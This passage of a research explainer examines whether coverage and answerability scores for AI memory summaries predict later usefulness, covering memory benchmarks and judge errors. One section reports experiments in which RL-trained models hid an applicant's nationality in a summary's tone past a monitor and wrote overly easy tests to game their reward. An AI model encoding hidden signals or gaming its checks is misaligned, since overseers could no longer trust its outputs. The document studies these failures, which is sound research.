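# Whether information-preservation scores predict the later usefulness of AI memory summaries

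## Memory summaries and the need for an immediate score

A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount of text at a time. AI assistants that work with the same person or on the same project for weeks therefore often have a memory outside the model. After a conversation, or at intervals during it, a model writes a short account of what happened, called a memory summary, which the assistant reads in later sessions instead of the original conversation. The summary may be a single paragraph or a set of short entries.

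*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) lists several drawbacks of keeping everything instead of summarizing it. Long inputs take more computation and mix useful evidence with repetition and outdated statements, and models are more likely to miss evidence in the middle of them. Summaries therefore have to be short, which means leaving some information out.

A preservation score measures how much of the source a summary retains, for instance by counting how many of the source's facts it states. Anyone who has the conversation and the summary can compute it immediately. Later usefulness is how much the summary improves answers or actions in future sessions, and benchmarks usually measure it as answer accuracy. Developers want later usefulness but can measure only preservation when the summary is written, and it is not obvious how well preservation scores predict later usefulness.

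### One fact, from conversation to answer

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent report on a model for writing memories, divides the work among three components. The writer turns a conversation into stored entries. When a question comes up later, the retriever selects some of those entries, and the reader uses them to answer.

*WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a user who talks with an assistant for three months about restaurants, travel plans and project deadlines, and then asks, "What Thai place did I mention liking in April?"

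The writer had to decide whether to keep the restaurant's name in April, at write time, before the question existed. If the user mentioned the place in passing during a conversation about a deadline, a summary may well leave it out. It may also keep only a vague version (the user likes Thai food), or reverse the meaning and record that the user disliked the place. Fei and colleagues built their training questions around such failures: omission, lost specificity, inverted meaning, and the loss of small facts beside a dominant topic. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with images and sound, adds the loss of visual detail when software turns a picture into a caption.

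Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, argue that summaries tend to lose the very details that precise questions need, such as exact values, rejected options, negations and dates, because those details look minor at write time. In their example a user reports having tried one database, Postgres, and then switching to another, Redis, because Postgres was too slow. A summary that recorded only "discussed Postgres and Redis" would have the topic right and would be no help to someone who asks which database is in use. (The authors work for xmemory, whose own memory system is their proposed remedy, so they have an interest in the diagnosis.)

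Even if the restaurant's name gets into memory, it has to last until the question is asked. Later writes may merge the entry with others, and Gou names the loss of details and conditions as the main risk of such merging. Later writes may also overwrite or delete the entry. *Uni-Mem* (2026) describes a method for training memory managers that has to account for this when assigning credit to writes. The simplest system that Yu and colleagues tested stores raw pieces of conversation and deletes the oldest when space runs out, so those from April would be deleted first. An entry can also survive intact but be wrong by June if the user has changed their mind about the restaurant.

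The system must then retrieve the right entries. A common method converts the question and every entry into lists of numbers and returns the few entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. This finds text on the same topic, but that text may not contain the answer. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing memory failures, traced one such case from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long multi-session conversations. The question was what a hand-painted bowl is a reminder of, and the answer is art and self-expression. The memory contained the relevant fragment, and a separate search routine ranked it first, but the system's own retriever missed it. Given the original remark, the model answered correctly, so only retrieval had failed. The question's wording may have made retrieval harder, because it calls the bowl Melanie's, while in the evidence Caroline is talking about her own. Questions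 that need several facts together are even harder. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) reports that systems often fail to find all the facts, or find them and then discard some before the answering model sees them.

Even when the reader has the right entry, it can overlook it or combine it wrongly with something else. If the entry is missing, the reader may name a plausible restaurant anyway, which Petrov and colleagues call a substitution failure. These cases look the same to the user, so *MemTrace* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the evidence was inaccessible or was accessible but unused.

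Yu and colleagues measured the loss at each stage by giving the same reader different text. They used the 500 questions of LongMemEval, a benchmark whose conversations average 121,000 tokens (word fragments), and limited the memory to 5,000 tokens, about 4 percent of the original. The reader received the original evidence passages, the entire memory, or only the retrieved entries. For ordinary summaries written by a language model, the share of correct answers, averaged over three readers, was 0.53 with the evidence, 0.44 with the whole memory and 0.38 with the retrieved entries. Accuracy therefore fell 9 percentage points at the writing stage and another 6 at retrieval.

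The 9 points are an upper limit on what the writer lost, since some of the gap may come from the format of the entries. The test marked nearly half the answers wrong even when the reader had the evidence, probably in part because an answer must contain the reference answer verbatim to count as correct. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses a similar method, replacing components with perfect stand-ins, and treats the result as evidence of which component is the likely cause, not as an exact measure of how much each one contributed.

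A preservation score measures only what the writer produced. A low score can be a sign that later answers will be poor, because a reader cannot reliably supply a fact that the writer left out. Later answers can also be poor when the score is high, since storage, retrieval or reading can still fail.

### Why developers want a score at write time

The simplest reason to score a summary immediately is that the question it needs to answer may come months later. The question about the restaurant came in June, but a developer may want to know in April whether the new summary writer is better than the old one. An early score also lets the system repair a bad summary while the original conversation is still available, which it may not be by June.

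Delay is a bigger problem in training, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward, and a reward based only on later answers arrives long after the model wrote the memory. *Mem-T* (2026), another method for training memory systems, reports a gap of hundreds of steps. *MemBuilder* (2026) describes the same problem with giving a single reward after dozens of sessions, which it says provides no feedback on individual writes.

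A later answer also does not show which part of the system was responsible for it. A wrong answer in June may be the fault of the writer, the retriever or the reader. A right answer is ambiguous too. Fei and colleagues point out that if developers train the writer and the reader together, answers can improve because the reading got better while the memory stayed as poor as before. *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) found that it is also hard to separate the effect of one rewrite of a memory from the effects of earlier ones. In that study, a model rewrote a running memory as it worked through a document, and the researchers compared how useful the memory was before and after each rewrite. Once the memory had some content, the two values stayed close together. Most of the new version's usefulness came from earlier rewrites, so a good result was weak evidence of the latest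 rewrite's quality.

Most stored facts never come up again. Fei and colleagues note that a long interaction may contain hundreds of useful facts and only a few questions. If 300 writes each store one fact, and 10 questions each need a different one, 290 writes go untested. If every write in the sequence shares the final score, a careless write gains credit when an unrelated question is answered correctly, and a good one loses credit when something unrelated goes wrong.

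The usual response is to generate questions immediately. Fei and colleagues cut conversations into chunks of about ten turns and had a model write questions about each, producing about 165,000 questions for some 58,000 chunks. They added "traps", which penalise the writer for storing pleasantries. *MemBuilder* and *Fine-Mem* (2026) also generate questions from the material just read. This solves the shortage, but because a model writes the questions by looking at the conversation, they may not resemble what the user will later ask. Fei and colleagues also used a separate set of questions that span several chunks or sessions, and gave it twice the weight.

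### A reward that ends with the session

Safety is another reason to use an immediate score. A later system reads the memory summary, so training that rewards the writer for results in later sessions rewards whatever wording produces those results, including wording whose effect no human reviewer would notice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing this incentive through myopic optimization, in which each step earns only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how promising the step looks. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates such an incentive at every later step. One of its experiments closely resembles a memory writer and its reader. A model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected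 the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always revealed the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely objected. Under myopic training, the model did not learn to do this.

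It is unclear how much this matters for today's memory systems. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more serious version, in which one instance of an AI leaves notes that spread bad values to later instances. Its author calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. Farquhar and colleagues also do not recommend their own method for current systems.

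The protection is also incomplete. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the loan summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision model and checking the decision, the hidden signal came back. Scoring a memory summary by how well a fixed reader performs a later task with it looks uncomfortably similar, even if the score arrives at once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a spectrum in which the method may come closer to ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on achieved outcomes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that their short-sighted learners behaved as intended until they added an outer process that repeatedly copied the better performers. The incentive to influence future inputs could then reappear. A developer who trains writers on an immediate score but keeps selecting the versions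 that do best in later sessions may be running a process of that kind. Myopic training also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as padding a summary with whatever the scorer counts.

The larger problem is that a writer trained on an immediate score learns about later needs only through that score. If the score measures the wrong things, the writer has no incentive to manipulate later sessions, but its summaries aren't much use in them either. *Learning What to Remember* provides some evidence of this problem, though from extracting information from documents rather than from conversations. When Tang and colleagues credited each rewrite only for its effect on the current passage, the rewrites often helped with that passage and hurt with later ones, or the reverse. Their full method, which also counts later passages, kept some rewrites that hurt at first but helped later, which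 an immediate score would have penalized.

### What it would mean for a score to predict

"Preservation scores predict later usefulness" can be any of four claims:

- Single facts: if the score counts a fact as preserved, later sessions will be able to use that fact.
- Pairs of summaries: of two summaries of the same conversation, the one with the higher score will be more useful.
- Systems: memory systems that score higher on average, over many conversations, also give better answers on average.
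- Training: a writer trained to raise the score will produce better results in later sessions.

Evidence for one of these does not establish another. *WhenLoss* compares systems. It counts how many of the names, dates and numbers in the correct answers survived in each system's memory, and the systems ranked much as they did on answers from the full memory. The paper's own method kept 70 percent of these details and had an answer score of 0.49, while ordinary model-written summaries kept 55 percent and had a score of 0.44. This count is evidence recall, which requires the later questions, so nobody could have computed it when the memory was written. The weakest system in the comparison simply discarded old text, and a score that separates systems this different can still be useless for choosing between two summaries from the same writer. A good average also does not establish that any particular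 fact will lead to a correct answer. The painted bowl was in the memory, and the answer was still wrong.

A score that is accurate for single facts isn't guaranteed to identify the better of two summaries either. Suppose one summary states 30 facts and another states 20, later sessions can use every one of them, and only five facts from the conversation ever matter. If the 30-fact summary has two of those five and the 20-fact summary has all five, the score correctly predicts that each fact can be used but ranks the less useful summary higher.

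Training a writer on the score changes the summaries it produces. A correlation found among ordinary summaries comes from writers that were not trained to raise the score, and a writer in training will find unusual texts that raise it by other means. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, its measured score climbed while its results on proper held-out tests stayed low, because it had learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. But a noisy score that often picks the worse of two summaries may still improve a writer if its errors are random enough to cancel out over many thousands of examples.

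## How coverage and answerability are scored

Developers mostly measure preservation in one of two ways. Source coverage is the share of the facts in a conversation that the memory summary states. Answerability is the share of a set of questions that a reader can answer correctly from the summary alone. (Some researchers instead estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the conversation.)

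Suppose a user tells an assistant six things about a holiday. She is going to Lisbon, her sister is coming, they leave on 14 May, the budget is 1,200 euros, she is allergic to shellfish, and she has looked at one hotel and rejected it. The writer stores one sentence: "The user is planning a trip to Lisbon with her sister."

### Source coverage

The scorer first splits the conversation into atomic facts, statements too small to split further. "She leaves for Lisbon on 14 May with her sister" becomes three facts (destination, date and companion), because a summary might include only some of them. There isn't one right way to split a conversation. If the scorer divided the rejected hotel into its name, the rejection and the reason, the list would have eight facts instead of six, and the same summary would score 2/8 instead of 2/6.

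The scorer may then give each fact a weight, $w_i$, for its importance. A judge, nowadays usually a language model, compares each fact with the summary and assigns a value $s_i$: 1 if the summary states the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Some judges also give 0.5 for a partial match. Coverage is the weighted share:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The same Lisbon summary scores differently depending on the weights. With equal weights, it scores 2/6. If Lisbon has a weight of 4, the sister 2 and everything else 1, it scores 6/10. If the allergy has a weight of 4, the hotel 2 and everything else 1, it scores 2/10.

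Scoring summaries against weighted lists of facts predates large language models. *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) describes the Pyramid method as one of the standard manual ways to evaluate a summary's content. Several people summarize the same material, and annotators break their summaries into short content units. Units that more people included get higher weights, and a new summary is scored by the weights of the units it contains. This takes a lot of human work, and the weights reflect what seemed important to people who had just read the source rather than what is needed later.

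Memory benchmarks can get a list of facts more easily by writing it before the conversation exists. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) invented 20 users with careers, relationships and changing tastes, generated roughly 15,000 weighted facts about them, and had a language model write long conversations around those facts. After each session, a judge model compares the memory system's new entries with every fact the session should have added. A developer with real conversations has no such list, so a model must extract the facts, and any fact it misses is not scored. If the same model also wrote the summary, it may well have missed the same facts both times.

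In this benchmark, Mem0, a widely used system, recorded 43 percent of the facts on a plain count and 65 percent on the weighted one. Chen and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that memory systems prioritize important facts. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from partial matches, which get half credit in the weighted score and appear to get none in the plain one.

A system can store a lot of other material without lowering its coverage score. MemOS had the highest coverage in the comparison, 74 percent, but it stored about 72,000 entries, compared with 16,000 to 23,000 for the other systems the researchers could score. It was also the worst at keeping out false details that the assistant had mentioned but the user had never confirmed. Comparing coverage therefore means little unless the summaries are about the same size.

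Extra material can also lower the accuracy of the model that reads it. In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the messages that contained the evidence for 40 questions, and it answered 77.5 percent correctly. Adding one or five other messages did no detectable harm. When they added all the surrounding messages, which lengthened the input from about 700 tokens to 30,000, accuracy fell to 42.5 percent. A coverage score would not have changed, because the input still contained all the evidence.

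### Answerability

Answerability is scored with questions instead of the list of facts. A person or a model writes questions from the source, a reader answers them using only the summary, and a grader compares the answers with reference answers. Suppose the questions about the holiday are where the user is going, with whom, and when. The summary gives the destination and the companion but not the date, so it scores 2/3. This is twice its unweighted coverage, solely because the questions cover only the most prominent parts of the conversation.

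The method is useful because it tests whether a reader can use the summary's wording, but errors by the reader and the grader also affect the score.

This approach also comes from research on news summaries. Eyal and colleagues built a metric called APES, which removes a name from a human-written reference summary and has a question-answering model fill the gap using the summary under test. For example, if the reference includes Arsenal's 1-0 win over Burnley, one question is who beat Burnley 1-0. The score is the share of gaps that the model fills correctly. The reference summaries themselves scored 85.5 percent, even though the questions were made from them. The answering model's errors probably account for most of the missing 14.5 points.

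APES correlated slightly better with human evaluation than the usual alternative, ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. The correlation with human Pyramid scores was 0.61 for APES and 0.59 for the version of ROUGE that counts single words. These figures come from one topic, investigations and trials, because the reference summaries on the other topics contained too few names to make questions from. A metric based only on questions about names can't measure whether a summary kept a budget or an allergy.

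*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) introduced a similar metric, QAEval, which matched or beat the best existing metrics at ranking summarization systems. According to the paper, QAEval's two bottlenecks are the model that answers the questions and the check on whether its answers are right. Answering models have since improved greatly, but checking answers is still a source of error.

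A reader can also answer correctly without the summary, by guessing or from general knowledge. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues removed all the evidence from the memory, the model still got 10 percent of the questions right. A developer can allow for this by asking the same questions with no summary and comparing the results.

### Who chose the facts and the questions

Who chose the facts or questions, and what they knew when they chose, matters most for prediction. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, measured the effect of this choice with human readers. For each of 100 news articles, they wrote four questions from a human-written reference summary and another four from the full article. Graduate students then tried to answer the questions using the article, the reference summary or a summary by one of eight automatic systems.

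With the reference summaries, the students could answer 89 percent of the questions that came from those summaries, but only 54 percent of the questions that came from the articles. The share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 54 to 27 percent. With the automatic summaries, students could answer just under half of the questions on average, whichever source the questions came from.

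The source of the questions changed the comparison between human and automatic summaries. On questions from the reference summaries, those summaries scored 89 percent and BRIO, the best automatic system, scored 58 percent. On questions from the articles, BRIO was marginally ahead. The systems still ranked similarly overall on the two sets of questions, with correlations above 0.8. The bias was greatest for the summaries that had supplied the questions. Something similar could happen with memory if one model writes both the summary and the questions, since it would tend to ask about what it had included in the summary.

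Even the questions from the full articles were written by people who had the article in front of them, unlike a user asking weeks later. If the user plans a second trip to Lisbon and asks which hotel she decided against last time, the summary scores 0, whether its earlier score was 2/6, 6/10 or 2/3.

To measure evidence recall, researchers list the facts needed to answer each later test question and compute the share of those facts that survives in memory. For the hotel question, the share is 0/1. The judge may work exactly as it does for source coverage, but researchers can't list the required facts until the later question exists.

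| Score | Basis for the facts or questions | Available at write time | Lisbon summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source coverage, equal weights | The conversation | Yes | 2/6 |
| Source coverage, weights 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The conversation and a view of what is important | Yes | 6/10 |
| Answerability: where, with whom, when | Questions written from the conversation | Yes | 2/3 |
| Evidence recall: the rejected hotel | The later question | No | 0/1 |

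Researchers' names for these scores often hide this distinction. The "memory recall" of Chen and colleagues is a form of source coverage, because the judge checks everything that a session should have added to memory. In *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "evidence coverage" to mean evidence recall, because their score starts from the evidence for known questions. They also apply it to the entries that the retriever selected, not to everything in memory, so a low score may result from poor retrieval rather than poor memory writing.

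Benchmarks can also make coverage and answerability harder to separate. Chen and colleagues used the same facts to score coverage and to generate their test questions, and linked the answers to those facts. (One of the six question types instead asks about details that the conversations never mention, to test whether the system makes up an answer.) Using the same facts for both gives their coverage score an advantage that a developer's wouldn't have, because a real user may well ask about something the developer's list left out.

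### Usefulness beyond question answering

Pu and colleagues also had students label news articles by topic and rate how similar two articles were, using either the full texts or summaries. Summaries worked about as well as the articles for both tasks, and the reference summaries worked slightly better. A likely reason is that the students needed the gist and the extra detail made the tasks harder. For instance, they tended to assign too many labels to longer texts.

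The study then compared these results with scores from 14 automatic metrics, most of which measure how closely a summary resembles the reference. The metrics were good at ranking systems by how well their summaries supported question answering, with correlations between 0.7 and 1, but most did much worse on the other tasks. SummaQA, a question-based metric, had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of article-based questions that students could answer, but only 0.24 with their accuracy at labelling. GPT-3's summaries, which were general and short on detail, ranked second among the texts compared for labelling and second to last for question answering.

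The labelling result deserves some caution because there were only eight automatic systems, and their labelling scores all lay between 0.88 and 0.90, leaving very little difference for any metric to predict. The study also used news articles, human readers, and summarizers from 2022 or earlier. The strong correlations for question answering apply to whole systems. Pu and colleagues found much lower correlations for individual summaries, so the metrics are less useful to a developer choosing between two summaries of the same conversation.

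### Strict and loose matching

A judge needs a rule for facts that are correct but have lost detail. Suppose the writer had stored "a trip to Portugal with a relative", which contains two such facts. A strict judge would give 0/6, a judge that awards half credit would give 1/6, and a very lenient one would give 2/6.

Sheng and colleagues publish their judge's instructions, which are strict. A stored memory covers a fact only if it includes the same people, places, events, numbers, dates and important qualifiers. Synonyms are acceptable, so "steamed soup dumplings" counts as *xiao-long-bao*, but the broader category "dim sum" does not. If the fact is that someone spent 200 yuan on a book, a memory containing only "bought a book" scores zero.

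This strictness suits questions about exact details, since a memory without the book's price is useless for answering how much the book cost. But the rule also gives no credit for the questions a vaguer memory is enough to answer. "Li Ming ate dim sum in Shanghai" scores zero against the fact that he ate *xiao-long-bao* in the city's Lujiazui district, although it would be enough to answer which city he ate in.

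Chen and colleagues use a looser judge. It accepts any wording, giving full credit if the stored entries logically imply the fact and half credit if they contain part of it. When entries contradict each other, the judge uses the one that scores highest. A memory with both "leaves on 14 May" and "leaves on 24 May" would get full credit for the date, although a reader would have to guess which is right.

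The preservation score and the test of later usefulness can also differ in strictness. Sheng and colleagues grade final answers with the standard instructions from the LoCoMo benchmark, under which the judge should be generous and accept an answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. If the question is what Li Ming ate, "dim sum" might pass as an answer even though the memory behind it scores zero for evidence. That disagreement would come from the grading rules and would not show whether preservation predicts usefulness.

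### Errors by the judge

Language-model judges also make mistakes in applying whatever rule they have. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a missing fact with probability $a$ and wrongly rejects a stated fact with probability $b$. A summary whose true coverage is $c$ will then score, on average,

$$c(1-b) + (1-c)a.$$

If scoring misses 10 percent of the facts a summary preserves and credits 10 percent of the facts it omits, summaries with true coverage of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.74 and 0.58 on average. The better summary still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks by a fifth. Chance matters much more when the list of facts is short. With six facts, one mistake moves the score by 17 percentage points.

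Judging errors distort comparisons more when they affect some systems more than others. Yu, Zhao and colleagues had three experts check every label that an answer judge assigned on two benchmarks. On LongMemEval, 34 of 1,300 labels were wrong, split almost evenly between wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. On LoCoMo, 294 of 3,768 were wrong, and all but one were correct answers that the judge had rejected, some for trivial differences such as "3" against "3 weddings". Correcting the LoCoMo labels raised the memory system LightMem's score from 0.47 to 0.58 but NanoMemory's only from 0.68 to 0.72, and some pairs of systems swapped ranks. The experts also found mistakes in the reference answers to 19 of the 314 LoCoMo questions.

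Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. Sheng and colleagues had models from three companies grade the same 408 responses and found very high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.84 and 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But all three models may make the same mistake, such as rejecting "3" when the reference answer is "3 weddings". The test also appears to have covered the answer judge but not the strict evidence judge, which has to make finer distinctions.

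### Faithful summaries that leave out what is needed

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. If a user says that she is allergic to shellfish and is planning a trip to Lisbon with her sister, a summary that mentions only the trip is faithful, but it won't help someone choose a restaurant for her. Coverage measures how much of the source's information the summary includes, so leaving out the allergy lowers it.

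Memory systems can do well on one and badly on the other. Among the entries from Memobase that corresponded to a fact on the list in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 92 percent were accurate, yet it had recorded only 15 percent of the facts. (Its entries on other matters were much less accurate.)

The judge that Yu, Zhao and colleagues use scores faithfulness and utility separately, each from 0 to 2. For faithfulness, it compares the stored text only with the original messages. For utility, it uses the reference answer and the reasoning behind it to assess whether the text helps answer the question. The instructions explicitly allow a memory to score 2 for faithfulness and 0 for utility. On 100 examples, the judge matched the experts' verdict 91 times for faithfulness and 85 times for utility.

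*LazyMem* describes a system that keeps the original messages and compresses them after a question arrives, so its judge can assess whether the compressed text is useful for that question. Only the faithfulness score could also work at write time, before the question is known.

Omitting a fact from an otherwise accurate summary is especially harmful when an answer needs several facts. In one of the failures that Yu, Zhao and colleagues examined, answering the question required subtracting a sale price of $325,000 from a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000. The compressed memory kept the pre-approval but dropped the price, so it had half of the evidence but could not support any part of the answer.

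Average evidence recall can hide whether each question has all the evidence it needs. An average of 0.5 may mean that half the questions have all their evidence, or that every question has half of what it needs, and a reader will do far better in the first case. If a memory keeps each fact with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, a question that needs three facts will have all of them only about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). In the test with 40 questions, removing a single message of evidence cut accuracy from 77.5 percent to 18 percent, and removing all the evidence cut it to 10 percent. Some questions had only one message of evidence, but the same pattern held for those that had several.

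## How benchmarks measure later usefulness

Benchmarks simulate later sessions by supplying past conversations and questions about them. Much of the research relies on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM.

### Where the conversations come from

None of the three benchmarks follows real users over time. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, in which language models play pairs of characters who chat over up to 32 sessions. Each character has a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators edited the dialogues for consistency. According to *AMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system, the set in common use has only 10 conversations. Each conversation is between two companions, with no assistant.

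*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 500 questions with a separate history of chats between a user and an assistant. A few sessions in each history contain the evidence for the answer, and the rest are unrelated sessions from simulated chats and public chat datasets. Each history has around 50 sessions in the standard version, LongMemEval-S, and 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens in a larger version.

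Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, object that joining unrelated sessions makes the parts easy to tell apart. For their benchmark, BEAM, models wrote a plan for each conversation and then both sides of the dialogue, in 19 domains including coding, therapy and trip planning. Two human raters gave the conversations 4.57 out of 5 for realism, based on samples because the conversations were too long to read in full.

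| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| Tokens per history | About 16,600 | About 115,000 | About 100,000 to 10 million |
| Questions per history | About 154 (usual subset) | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens per question | About 110 | About 115,000 | About 5,000 to 500,000 |

### What the questions ask

Most of the questions test one of five abilities. The invented questions below illustrate these abilities with the Lisbon trip. In this example, the user buys flights for 300 euros on 30 April and, a few days later, moves the departure from 14 to 21 May.

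| Ability | Question | Correct answer | What the memory must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | What is my budget for Lisbon? | 1,200 euros | One detail |
| Multi-session reasoning | How much of the budget is left after the flights? | 900 euros | The budget and the price, from different sessions |
| Knowledge update | When do we leave? | 21 May | The new date, marked as current |
| Temporal reasoning | How long before we leave did I buy the flights? | Three weeks | The purchase date and the new departure date |
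| Abstention | Which hotel did my brother suggest? | The user never mentioned one | Nothing |

Benchmarks test different mixes of abilities. More than half of the commonly used LoCoMo questions (841 of 1,540) need only one piece of evidence, and Wu and colleagues point out that LoCoMo doesn't test updated facts. About half of LongMemEval's questions require multi-session or temporal reasoning. BEAM has two questions per conversation for each of ten abilities, which include the five in the table as well as resolving contradictions, ordering events and following standing instructions. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) argues that tests of explicit factual recall are too narrow, and adds cases in which a reply must respect something the user said earlier.

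Preservation scores are poorly suited to abstention questions, because an empty memory can get full marks. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a reader only the memory entries linked to each question's evidence. Abstention questions have no evidence, so the reader received no entries, and every system tested scored 100 percent on them. These questions make up 10 percent of BEAM and 6 percent of LongMemEval.

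LoCoMo also has unanswerable questions, in its "adversarial" category, but many papers leave that category out. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports that this leaves 1,540 of the 1,986 questions. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) says it excludes the category because most of the systems it compares don't support such questions. Zep, a company with its own memory product, attributes the exclusion to missing reference answers. LoCoMo scores therefore usually don't penalize systems for inventing answers when they have no evidence.

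### Who writes the questions, and when

Wu and colleagues wrote LongMemEval's questions before its conversations. They listed 164 user attributes, such as belongings and life events, and had a model write background paragraphs about them. The model then proposed questions and answers based on these paragraphs, and human experts filtered and rewrote them all. The experts then broke each answer into statements of evidence.

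Next, a model wrote a separate conversation around each statement, with instructions to reveal it indirectly. For instance, a user might mention buying a car last month while asking for help with car insurance. People edited the conversations and marked where the evidence was, so researchers can calculate evidence recall as well as answer accuracy.

For BEAM, Tavakoli and colleagues had a model add items to each stage of the conversation plan so that questions could cover contradictions, changed facts and instructions. After the conversation was generated, another model picked items from the plan that suited a particular ability, wrote a question and answer from them, and cited the messages containing the evidence. Human reviewers kept only valid questions. Maharana and colleagues based LoCoMo's questions on finished conversations.

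Whoever finalized a BEAM or LongMemEval question knew the evidence and wanted to test a particular ability, whether the question was written before or after the conversation. Users ask because they need something, and they may not remember whether they told the assistant about it. They may also ask about parts of a conversation that would only be padding in a benchmark.

A memory writer could do well on LongMemEval by storing every personal fact about the user, even if it dropped the content of the tasks the assistant helped with. Most of the benchmark's questions are about the user, and only 56 of the 500 ask what the assistant said in a single session. But the writer's summaries would not help someone who returns for the code they wrote with the assistant last month. A preservation score that counts personal facts could therefore accurately predict the writer's LongMemEval result but poorly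 predict how useful its summaries would be to this person.

LongMemEval hides the evidence more realistically, since real users also mention important things in passing. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants on 97 of the questions, using short histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT with GPT-4o got 58 percent right, compared with 92 percent when the same model read the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, while the other assistant, Coze, often failed to record facts that users gave indirectly. The versions tested are now two years old, but a write-time score should be able to detect these failures if its list of facts includes the incidental ones.

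The number of questions per history also affects how well coverage predicts usefulness. LoCoMo has about one question for every 110 tokens (roughly 80 words) of conversation. That many questions must involve a large share of what the speakers said, so a summary that covers more of the source will usually contain more of the evidence needed to answer them. Coverage should therefore predict LoCoMo scores reasonably well, but it is much less certain to predict usefulness to someone who asks only a few questions about a long history.

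### How the grader decides

A common automatic score on LoCoMo is F1, which measures word overlap. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "21 May", the correct answer "You leave with your sister on 21 May" gets 0.4, because only two of its eight words match. The wrong answer "14 May" gets 0.5. Substring matching, which requires the answer to contain the reference word for word, scores both answers correctly. But it rejects "May 21st" and accepts "either 14 May or 21 May".

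Researchers therefore increasingly rely on a model as a judge. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports both word overlap and a judge's scores. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) also reports both, using three runs of the judge to show how much its scores vary. Wu and colleagues found that their judge for LongMemEval agreed with human experts more than 97 percent of the time.

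The choice of grader can change scores a lot. GPT-4o, given only the evidence sessions, answered 87 percent of LongMemEval's questions correctly according to Wu and colleagues' judge. The readers in *WhenLoss* were different models and scored 53 percent under substring matching. That stricter rule probably explains much of the gap.

Model judges can also accept too many wrong answers. In Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a blog post without peer review, a judge accepted up to 63 percent of answers the auditors had deliberately made wrong. If a judge accepted 63 percent of all wrong answers and every right one, systems with true accuracies of 60 and 80 percent would score 85.2 and 92.6 percent, reducing the 20-point difference between them to about 7 points.

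This seems to conflict with the expert check in *LazyMem*, where nearly all of the judge's mistakes on LoCoMo were correct answers that it had rejected. But those experts checked answers from real memory systems, and deliberately misleading answers may be much harder to catch. The judge's instructions also matter. For questions that combine several facts, the judge in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) also checks whether the response uses the retrieved memories appropriately, which the standard LoCoMo instructions, being more generous, don't require.

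Penfield Labs found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers (6.4 percent), including invented facts and mistakes about time. Experts in *LazyMem* found a similar rate, 6.1 percent, which makes the figure in Penfield's blog post more credible. A memory that preserved the true fact would lose the point on these questions, so under an accurate judge even a perfect system should score only about 94 percent. A much higher score suggests a lenient judge or a system that reproduces the errors.

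Programming mistakes can matter even more. AutoMem, another memory-system developer, found that its LoCoMo grader searched for dates in the questions instead of the answers. Fixing this raised its score on temporal questions from 22 to 92 percent. The grader had also given full marks on the adversarial questions, which have no reference answers.

### The correction to BEAM's judge

BEAM's annotators split each ideal answer into separate criteria, and a model judge scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. For questions about the order of events, the score uses Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how well two orderings agree.

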